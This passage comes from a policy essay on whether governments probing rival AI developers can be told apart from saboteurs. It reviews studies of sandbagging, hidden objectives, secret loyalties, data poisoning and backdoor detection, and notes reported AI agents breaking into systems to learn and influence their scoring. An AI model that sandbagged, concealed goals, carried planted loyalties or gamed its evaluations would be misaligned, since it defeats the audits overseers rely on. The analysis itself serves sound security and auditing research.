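Premise 2 therefore holds for some questions but not others. A government can usually find out without breaking in whether a rival has the computing power for a frontier model, but it needs an intrusion or the rival's consent to learn what the rival's unreleased models can do or what they aim at.

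## How much access inspection needs and how much tampering needs

According to premise 3, any access that is enough for inspection is also enough for tampering. Testing this requires comparing the access each activity needs. Five kinds of access cover most cases: sending queries to a model, reading its weights, reading its training data, changing the weights or the data, and controlling the machines that do the training.

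The access an inspector needs depends on the question. A rival may want to know how much computing power a developer is using, what its models can do, what goals they have, or whether they have hidden behaviours that appear only in rare circumstances.

### Computing power and capabilities

Satellite images and chip counts show roughly how much computing power a developer has, but finding out how the developer uses it requires internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company used its machines and look for large undisclosed training runs. An auditor who sees allocation records and samples of training logs can still miss such a run. To catch even fairly small ones at a company that is trying to deceive them, auditors would need tamper-evident logs across its whole infrastructure,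 unannounced visits, and laboratory tests that destroy some of the chips to check for tampering. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "treaty-grade" assurance and judges it infeasible today, though it might become feasible in late 2027 if investment starts soon.

A copy of the weights would not help answer this question, because it contains no record of what else the machines were doing. But a spy might learn more from ordinary logs than an invited auditor would, because a company that does not suspect a spy has little reason to falsify its records.

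Capabilities are easier to study through queries, provided that the inspector can get at the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what testers can learn with different kinds of access. Testers who can only send queries do find dangerous capabilities, but their results depend on how skilfully they prompt, and the safety filters on a commercial version can hide what the underlying model could do. If testers can also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, they can estimate its performance more precisely than by sampling answers. If they can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own examples, they may bring out abilities that prompts do not reveal.

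Queries can also mislead inspectors, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use might perform badly in the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now make this distinction more often.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether inspectors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers, mostly from the British government's AI Security Institute, split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to perform below their real ability unless a secret trigger was present. The other team had to identify those two. It had the weights of all five models and 160 person-hours, but in the first phase it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected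 all three honest models, and the only model it was confident was fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers.

Part of this failure came from poor judgement rather than limited access. The inspectors relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal computations had correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also produced false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the results.

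In the second phase the inspectors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they got two of the five right. That score understates what training can do. Training on a single correct example of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task, but the team ran out of time to try this where it would have exposed the second one. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it did not reliably show which models had been hiding abilities. That would not matter to a rival that only wants to know how capable a model is. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in a model trained to respond to a trigger than in one that underperforms for reasons of its own. Both of their sandbaggers also came from the same original model.

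The most effective capability test in this contest therefore involved changing the model. But the inspector only has to change a copy, which a foreign agency could retrain at home as often as it liked.

### Goals and hidden behaviour

Finding out what a model aims at is harder, because there is no benchmark for it. In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then searched the model for it, using different tools and access. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

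*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking such a model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal computations down into recognisable concepts, could recover the objective, but they require white-box access.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the experiment by Marks and his colleagues was easier than a real inspection in one respect. It included no honest models, so an inspector could not raise a false alarm. A government that has copied a rival's model does not know whether it hides anything, and a wrong accusation could do as much harm as a missed secret. Taylor and colleagues included honest models in their contest partly because this and other earlier contests had none.

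*AuditBench* tests more models and gives a less clear picture of how much white-box access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent audited the models, using different tools in different runs, and ended each run with ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour.

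Using only ordinary conversation, the agent guessed right 35.5 per cent of the time. Its best tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. White-box tools did worse. On models that had learned their secret from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they slightly lowered it. The effect of white-box tools also varied between individual models. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one run out of 16 by conversation, eight with sparse autoencoders (a white-box tool), and 15 with the best black-box tools. Another model gave researchers from the AI company Anthropic nothing but praise,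 and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this.

The benchmark may understate how much reading the weights adds. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use their tools more effectively. The black-box tools also required access that a customer may not have, such as control over the first words of the model's answer, so a foreign agency with an ordinary account would probably do worse than the benchmark suggests.

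Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to what a government would fear. They trained models of three sizes to serve a particular politician's interests, but only in conversations that met narrow conditions. In those conversations the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. Auditors who could only send queries and did not know whom the model served never found the loyalty. Even when they knew the politician's name, their best method exposed it in 17 per cent of attempts. A government inspecting a rival's system might start with obvious suspects, such as the developer and the leaders of the developer's country, but on these figures even a correct guess would often fail to expose the loyalty.

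Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor 100 random examples from each of several training sets and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When one in eight examples in a set was poisoned, five of the seven that the monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one in three of those rated most worrying was poisoned. These counts are very small, but a single suspicious example may be enough to start an investigation.

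An attacker who expects someone to read the training data can try to disguise the poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. An inspector who reads the data can therefore find careless poisoning, but cannot rule out poisoning designed to avoid detection.

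### Searching the weights for backdoors

American intelligence agencies have funded years of research on what an inspector can find with only a model's weights. In 2019 their research agency, IARPA, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether someone who receives a finished model can detect a backdoor planted in it. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the original training data. A spy who has copied only the weights must also inspect the model without that data.

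*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, without running the model on any input. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the inspectors had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

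In tests on language models, the best detectors were consistently accurate only when the backdoors worked reliably. The report scores each detector by the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round limited to backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. When the organisers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5.

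Twelve models is a small sample, and an earlier round on question-answering models gave a different result. The evaluators also tried weaker backdoors in that round, and the median detector lost less than 0.05 points, so unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. But a detector's perfect score on one kind of backdoor is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Unreliable backdoors matter because one that works one time in three may be good enough for a spy who can try it repeatedly.

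Reese and colleagues call the largest models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Cryptographers have also proved that, in some kinds of model, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights. The programme found that models often develop flaws that behave like backdoors without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who finds such a flaw may not be able to tell whether anybody planted it.

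All of this work requires a copy of the weights and enough computing power to study it, but not permission to change anything on the rival's machines. Even with that access, the inspector lacks a method that gives a confident answer.

### Sabotage and subversion

How much access an attacker needs depends on whether the goal is sabotage or subversion. Banerjee and Aarne, who use the same distinction, think developers would detect most attempts to make a model less capable, since it would do worse on routine tests. Crude changes to the weights also leave traces. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros remain in the file, and adding random noise causes a sudden jump in errors compared with the versions developers save during training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a compromised model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. A developer can catch this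 by checking the file's digital fingerprint, unless the attacker can also alter the recorded fingerprint it is checked against.

An attacker who controls the training machines could instead introduce bugs or inefficiencies that slow the project down. Banerjee and Aarne leave this out of their study but find it quite plausible in an arms race between the United States and China. Such sabotage might be harder to notice than damage to a finished model, because large training runs have many ordinary faults.

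Subversion takes more skill, and routine tests are less likely to reveal it. The simplest version is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find, and Banerjee and Aarne consider a secret loyalty the most serious long-term threat. A model with such a loyalty would work for the attacker across many situations and adapt to avoid discovery, which they thought was beyond the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower loyalty that involved no planning.

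Attackers usually subvert a model through its training data, and Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two stages of training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, draws heavily on the public internet, so an attacker can put material where a developer will collect it. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, relies mostly on private data that an attacker generally needs someone or something on the inside to reach. But outsiders can sometimes influence post-training too. If a developer trains on its users' ratings, for example, a group of users could coordinate them to push the model in a direction they want.

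Banerjee and Aarne give a real-world example that needed no intrusion. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Users could then exploit the planted text to bypass the model's safety guardrails. The example comes from an account the researcher co-wrote. The case is evidence that an individual can subvert a well-known company's model from outside, at least to this limited extent.

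### How much poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase.

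The backdoor needed more than 100 poisoned documents, and 250 were enough in models of every size tested. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An inspector reading documents from that training set at random would need to read more than 400,000 to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one, assuming that the documents were of similar length, so the AI monitor that did well for Lamerton and Roger would have been of little use on a sample of 100.

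Making a model produce gibberish when someone uses a trigger is sabotage. Souly and colleagues also tested something closer to subversion. They fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. On Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which changed only their own version of the model.

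The largest model the researchers trained from scratch in these experiments was far smaller than a frontier model. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive a developer's later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex hidden policy, such as quietly passing on its users' data.

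Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that complicated behaviour does take more examples to train. In the same training set-up, a model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed trigger phrase every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the secret loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 examples to appear 70 per cent of the time. The experiments used post-training data and smaller models than anyone would use for serious espionage, so the ratio may differ in other cases. It still makes sense that a model needs more examples to learn when to serve a politician, and when not to, than to learn a fixed reply.

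An outsider could easily supply enough text for the simple attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical training set, well over a thousand times the share that was enough for their largest model. But an outsider cannot control whether the developer collects the poisoned text, whether it passes the filters, or whether it has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

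### How reading helps an attacker

An intruder who can read a developer's data filters relies much less on luck. These filters are programs that discard low-quality or suspicious material before training, and anyone who can read them can write material that passes. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal the passwords of several engineers at a leading AI company, study its data filters, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that the filters will accept. The company's next coding model inserts subtle security flaws into American software.

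The intruders in this story only read what is inside the company, then plant poisoned data through a route open to everybody. An administrator reviewing the company's systems would find no altered file, because the poisoned data arrived with the other material the company took from the internet. The case is invented, but each step resembles something that has happened or that researchers have done in an experiment. When a system takes in outside material, the distinction between read and write access is a poor guide to danger.

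Reading the weights also helps an attacker work out how to change an input. Suppose a model takes an input of *n* numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and produces a score that the attacker wants to raise. The attacker needs to know how the score responds to a small change in each number. With queries alone, the simplest method is to change the numbers one at a time, which takes about *n* queries for each small adjustment to the input, and an image can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. With the weights, the attacker can calculate all *n* responses together, using about as much computation as running the model a few times, then adjust the input and repeat. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount, but the same calculation suggests which substitutions are worth trying. Hoffman had this optimisation in mind when he wrote about box knowledge.

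Inspectors want the weights for the same reason. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists stronger attacks among the benefits of white-box access, since an auditor who wants to know how a model fails has to try to make it fail. If trigger inversion succeeds, for example, the inspector knows that the model has a backdoor and also has an input that activates it. If the flaw is a natural one, like those TrojAI found, the developer may not know about it. The inspector could report the flaw or use it in an attack.

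None of this is tampering, because a misleading input does not change the model, but the owner may not care much about the difference. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes access as a scale on which each step brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Someone who can rebuild the system can practise attacks on a copy, much as Buchanan's attackers test their code on a replica of the target's network.

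### The two requirements compared

| Access | What it offers an inspector | What it offers an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Much of what an available model can do. Rarely a well-hidden loyalty or backdoor. | Can search for misleading inputs by trial and error. Cannot change the model, unless the developer trains on users' feedback. |
| Reading the weights | A better estimate of the model's full abilities, by retraining a copy. Some hidden goals and backdoors, without certainty. | Cannot change the rival's model. Can craft misleading inputs far more cheaply and rehearse attacks on the copy. |
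| Reading the training data and filters | Signs of careless poisoning, and clues to what the model has learned. | Cannot change the data. Can see what kind of poisoned material would pass. |
| Changing the weights or data | Nothing that changing a copy would not also offer. | Sabotage or subversion. Private data usually require inside access, but public data require no intrusion. |
| Controlling the training machines | How the developer uses its computing power, and whether the model under inspection is the one in use. | Everything above, as well as swapping models, slowing down training and falsifying records. |

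Premise 3, read as a statement about permissions, is wrong for three of the four questions. An inspector can investigate capabilities, goals and hidden behaviour using a copy of the weights and the data, which leaves the originals unaltered. The access needed for inspection overlaps most with the access needed for tampering when the question is about computing power, because the evidence is in the machines themselves. The overlap also grows with the inspector's distrust. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that when the stakes are very high, a very sceptical party would not rely on even several years of white-box access, because the company might have compromised the monitoring. A rival government is likely to be that sceptical. It would want to know that the model it examined was the one in use and that there was no other, which would require extensive access to the machines.

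The premise is more convincing as a description of what intruders do in practice. The weights of a frontier model fill very large files, and sending them out of a data centre may set off an alarm, so an intruder might prefer to test the model where it is. That requires permission to run programs on the rival's machines, which is more access than reading files requires. A stolen copy also goes out of date when the developer trains the model further, so a government that wanted to monitor the model over time would have to stay inside the rival's systems or keep returning, as Buchanan's intruders do.

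Poisoning through public data also weakens the premise, because attackers can use it even against a developer that keeps out every intruder. A probe therefore adds little to the existing risk of a crude backdoor. It adds more to the risk of elaborate tampering, such as instilling a loyalty that appears only in the right circumstances. To do this, an outside attacker would have to get a large amount of carefully designed material past filters it had never seen, and a read-only probe would be enough for it to learn how.

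## What the target can conclude when it discovers a probe

A target that discovers a probe can sometimes tell whether the intruder came to inspect or to tamper. An investigator who catches an intruder rewriting training data, for example, knows the intruder came to tamper. Premise 4, which says the target cannot tell, is therefore false if taken literally. But most discoveries are less conclusive, and the important question is how far each one should change the target's beliefs about the intruder's purpose.

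### Distinguishability as a likelihood ratio

Jervis asked whether offensive and defensive postures look alike. For a single probe, the target can answer this question with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of observing the probe if the intruder planned an attack, divided by the probability of observing it if the intruder only wanted information. A ratio of 1 means that the probe is no evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the probe points to an attack.

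Here is an illustration with invented figures. A government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has hostile intent, meaning that it plans to attack the government's AI systems. If the rival does, the government has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a certain kind of probe. If the rival only wants information, the chance is 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostile intent once the government has seen the probe is

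(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14 per cent.

The government's estimate has risen only slightly, from 10 to 14 per cent. Whether it should act depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. Suppose that responding does one unit of harm, whether or not an attack was coming, and stops the attack if there was one. Suppose also that ignoring a real attack would do eight units of harm. Responding is then the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, so the small rise is enough to justify a response. Any evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 1.3 would have raised the estimate past that threshold.

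The result depends on the government already being close to the threshold. If it had started at 5 per cent, the same probe would have raised its estimate to only 7 per cent, and it would have done nothing. A probe with a ratio of exactly 1 would never change anyone's decision. So when spies and attackers look the same, the target's alarm depends on what it already believed and what it stands to lose. Buchanan lists three things likely to sway leaders who find an intrusion: how much they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they consider network intrusions in general. In the illustration, trust determines the starting probability, and the importance of the network mostly determines the harm from ignoring an attack. A government that expected its leading AI model to decide a war would rate that harm far above eight.

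Governments can also respond in more than one way. Changing passwords takes so little effort that it is worthwhile on slight suspicion, while retaliation needs much better evidence.

Now suppose the government sees a different kind of probe, one it would have only a 3 per cent chance of seeing if the rival just wanted information. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the probability of hostile intent rises to 77 per cent.

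| | Probe common among harmless rivals | Probe rare among harmless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it if the rival plans an attack | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of seeing it if the rival only wants information | 60% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 30 |
| Probability of hostile intent after seeing it | 14% | 77% |
| Probability of hostile intent after not seeing it | 3% | 1% |

Seeing no probe reassures the government in both columns. A harmless rival provides that reassurance 40 per cent of the time in the first column and 97 per cent of the time in the second. Otherwise, the government sees a probe and becomes more suspicious. In the second column, a peaceful state can therefore nearly always avoid looking like an aggressor, which Jervis thought would all but abolish the dilemma.

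This assumes the government is good at noticing intruders. If it noticed only half as many in every case, finding the rare kind of probe would still raise its estimate to 77 per cent, but finding none would lower it from 10 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

### Clues to an intruder's purpose

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, asked whether intrusions could push a future crisis between the United States and China into war. No such crisis had happened since the two countries acquired offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so they relied on leaders' statements, published and leaked policies, and Chinese writings, and called their findings tentative. Much of their argument depends on whether a government could tell spying from preparation for an attack, which the Pentagon calls operational preparation of the environment.

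Some clues suggest that an intruder is preparing an attack rather than spying. The intruder may try out small attacks or suddenly communicate more with code already planted in the network. An intrusion that began just before or during a crisis is more suspicious than an old one. An intruder who is easy to find may not have bothered to hide because they planned to use the access at once. Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and power lines, are more likely to be targeted for attack preparation than for spying. But none of these clues is reliable. For example, an attack can come without any extra communication, and ordinary spying can produce plenty of it.

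The timing of a probe is especially easy to misread. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that states search their networks harder in a crisis, so they tend to find intruders then, including some who have been there for years. A government that confuses the date of discovery with the date of entry will find the timing ominous, even though it results from the government's own search.

A target that correctly judges an intruder's purpose may later be wrong, because intruders who came to collect information can start preparing an attack without leaving any new trace. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 began as spies. Because the target could miss such a change, an intruder could not convincingly promise to do no harm.

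Some officials see little point in distinguishing between intruders' motives. After a Russian intrusion into Pentagon systems in 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that it couldn't be good for anyone to be inside American networks, "whatever their motivation". Others have tried to learn more by breaking in themselves, as the United States did when it hacked back into Russian computers to gather intelligence during the Moonlight Maze intrusions. A target that cannot tell what a probe is for therefore has a defensive reason to launch its own.

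### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI said with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They explained in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that neither the choice of targets nor the hackers' behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. After getting in, the hackers explored the network, stole passwords and then did very little except return over the years to check that their access still worked and collect fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

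Joyce (2024), a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, told Congress in *The Threat to Our Nation's Critical Infrastructure Posed by Cyberattacks* that the hackers "were not there to steal information", and that alarms designed to detect large amounts of data leaving a network were therefore useless against them. Some of the intrusions were in Guam, which has American air and naval bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Landers (2024) reported that Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, went further and said there was "no pure intelligence-gathering rationale" for such intrusions. Gallagher slightly exaggerated, since any military would like to know how a rival's ports and power lines work, but curiosity alone hardly explains why the group kept renewing its access for years.

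Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries also signed, concluded that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services track their targets' communications and movements around the world. The hackers reportedly got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (2025), Lonergan and Poznansky treat the campaign as classic espionage on an unusual scale. They note that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon used some of the same techniques, but that Salt Typhoon's access was useful immediately, whereas Volt Typhoon's was valuable mainly for later use.

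A break-in at a water company is stronger evidence of planned sabotage than one at a telephone company, because spies seldom bother with water companies. A telephone company attracts spies, but an enemy might also want to shut it down. Burton (2026), in *Espionage or War Preparation?*, examined how investigators inferred intent in these cases and found that identical access served different purposes and that the choice of victim was the best evidence. That fits the agencies' account, but Burton's findings come from documents, and governments seldom publish their most sensitive evidence.

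The two lists of victims also overlap, since both include communications and transport companies. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports new research tracing a three-year operation against government and defence networks as well as infrastructure. A defence network would be valuable to a spy. If the research is right, Volt Typhoon's targets are more mixed than they looked in 2024, and a defender who finds the group in a government office can conclude less than one who finds it at a waterworks.

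Another clue for analysts was who the intruders worked for. Martin's *Typhoons in Cyberspace* attributes Salt Typhoon to a state intelligence service and Volt Typhoon to the Chinese army's cyber unit. This clue would be less useful if the intruders were American, because the same general has led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

It also took a long time to reach a confident judgement. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Volt Typhoon began breaking in around the middle of 2021, and in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. The agencies reached high confidence almost nine months later, a delay that a government in a crisis could not accept. By Joyce's account, discovering the campaign took foreign intelligence combined with data from private companies,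 so the defenders had more evidence than the traces in any one network. An AI company acting alone would not have the foreign intelligence.

China publicly described Volt Typhoon as an international ransomware gang. But Fox News' *China linked to major US cyberattack during Biden's term* relays an account from anonymous sources in which Chinese officials connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If that account is accurate, the best confirmation of the agencies' reading came from Chinese officials themselves. No attack has confirmed that reading, but this does not refute it. Lonergan and Poznansky observe that Washington accused Russia in 2018 of entering American energy, nuclear and water systems, and that as of early 2025 Russia did not appear to have used the access to attack.

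### What the choice of target reveals in AI

Inspectors and attackers both want access to a frontier developer's model weights, as they would with a telephone company but not with a waterworks. The target therefore can conclude little about an intruder's purpose from the fact that it reached the weights, since an inspector and an attacker are about equally likely to do so (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

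Older targets have the same problem. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, an article published by the CIA, gives the example of a hacker inside a defence manufacturer who may want to steal data, interfere with the weapons themselves, or arrange access for a later attack. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for a cyber attack on its deterrent.

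A probe found in certain other parts of an AI developer's systems would reveal more about the intruder's purpose. Someone who controls the cooling equipment in a large AI data centre could stop a training run, but would learn almost nothing about the model. CISA mentions that Volt Typhoon's access could have allowed it to manipulate the heating and air conditioning in server rooms. Anyone planning to swap the model might have to alter the developer's record of its weights' digital fingerprints, but reading that record reveals nothing about what the model can do. Internal reports on a new model's capabilities, by contrast, are valuable to a spy but offer little opportunity to damage the model.

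A government that only wanted to inspect could therefore look less threatening by keeping to the reports and staying away from the cooling controls and the fingerprints. This would work only if the target could see where the intruder had been. Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs to hide its activity, and a spy has the same reason to delete them.

The target may learn more from what the intruder did than from where it went. An inspector has very little reason to alter the weights or the training data on the developer's own machines, so an alteration there is strong evidence of tampering. The mere fact that an intruder changed something is not, because spies also change systems to keep their access. Salt Typhoon's hackers, for example, altered the rules that decide which traffic a router accepts and opened extra ways in. The target learns even less from finding no changes, because an intruder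 who has read the data filters can send poisoned documents past them from outside, and one who has permission to alter files may not have used it yet.

The amount an intruder copies could easily mislead an AI company about the intruder's intent. The Volt Typhoon hackers took little except passwords, which suggested they were preparing for an attack. But an inspector who tested a model on the developer's own machines would also take little. A large theft wouldn't prove that the intruder only wanted information, because an attacker needs a copy of the weights to rehearse on.

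A long intrusion is also weak evidence of the intruder's purpose. Salt Typhoon's spies kept their access for years, and an inspector following a model's development might do the same. The stage of development at which the intruder arrives is slightly better evidence, because an attacker who wants to plant a behaviour through training must act before training ends, while an inspector can wait for the finished model. But many inspectors would not want to wait, since they cannot study an unfinished model from outside.

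Analysts can combine weak clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Three clues with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would raise the 10 per cent in the earlier illustration to 27 per cent. This is valid only if the clues are independent given the intruder's intent. Spies and attackers both try to stay hidden, and that single decision may explain deleted logs, stolen passwords and low traffic. An analyst who counts these as separate clues will become too confident.

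The calculation also assumes that an intruder wants either to gather information or to attack, but some want to do both. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, mainly to learn how their work was scored, and that they also tried to influence the scoring.

Premise 4 is therefore close to true when an intruder has reached the weights and changed nothing the owner can see. It is much less true when the intruder is found in the cooling controls. The first case is a difficulty for the argument's critics, because an inspector with serious questions would most want to reach the weights.

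### Doubt after the discovery

Expelling an intruder takes time, and the owner may not know when it has succeeded. While telephone companies were trying to remove Salt Typhoon, CISA said it was "impossible for us to predict" when they would finish, Data Privacy and Security Insider reported.

The owner of an AI model must also ask what the intruder left in it. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and said it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. A host can largely support a claim that its files were not altered by comparing each one with a fingerprint from before the break-in. A developer that trains its own models has a harder task, because if the intruder tampered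 with the training data before the model was trained, the weights can match their fingerprint and still contain a backdoor.

Testing removes only some of the doubt. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder planted a backdoor, and that the owner's best test finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 5 per cent. Running the same test again will not help if it misses the same backdoors each time. To get the probability below 1 per cent, the owner would need a test that finds more than nine backdoors in ten. The best detectors in the TrojAI programme met that standard for reliable backdoors but not consistently for unreliable ones.

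The owner could go back to a version of the model from before the break-in if it knew when the break-in happened. CISA found that Volt Typhoon had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years. If an intruder had now been inside an AI company for that long, it would have arrived before the release of ChatGPT, and every version of every model the company sells would be suspect.

Retraining from scratch takes about as much computing as the original training did, and it ties up machines that could be training the next model. It also fails if the poisoned documents are still in the data, and the owner may not be able to find them all. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on what the model is used for. At a 5 per cent chance of a backdoor, it makes sense only if the backdoor would do about 20 times as much damage as retraining costs. A company might reasonably keep selling a chatbot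 at that risk, while a defence ministry might refuse to let the same model guard its networks.

Even if the company that owns the system is satisfied, it still has to persuade its customers and its government. They may not be able to examine the logs, and they know the company would like the matter to be over.

None of these remedies helps against an intruder who copied the weights. A company cannot cancel a stolen model as it would a stolen password, and the copy remains useful for rehearsing attacks until the company stops using the original.

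Some attacks try to undermine defenders' trust in their own models. One of Hoffman's examples is making a malware detector flag legitimate files until its users stop believing it. An attacker might achieve something similar by breaking into a training cluster, changing nothing and letting the owner find out. If the owner then withdrew or retrained the model, the attacker would have delayed the project. An inspector who got caught could cause the same delay by accident.

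## Inspection by consent and the trade-off between transparency and security

If rivals agree to inspect each other's AI systems, neither has to guess why the other is accessing its systems. But the inspectors may still learn things that would help their government attack, and the owner will consider this before letting them in. The same problem has undermined many attempts at arms control, and political scientists have tried to work out when it makes an agreement impossible.

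### When inspection is safe enough to accept

Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same settlement without it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation for why rivals arm anyway, fear of secret violations, is incomplete because a state could show its compliance by allowing inspection. They argue that states often refuse inspection because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring close enough to show compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can attack.

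In the model, state A monitors state B, which may try to arm. Over many periods, the two must divide something they both want. In each period, A either offers B a share or turns to conflict, which can mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accept the offer and try to arm. An attempt to arm costs B something and may take many periods to succeed. A may detect the attempt with its own spies and satellites, and is more likely to do so if B is open. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, since inspectors can pick out targets and recruit informants.

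Under an arms control deal, B refrains from arming and A offers it a larger share. The deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that A must be likely enough to catch B that secret cheating is not worthwhile:

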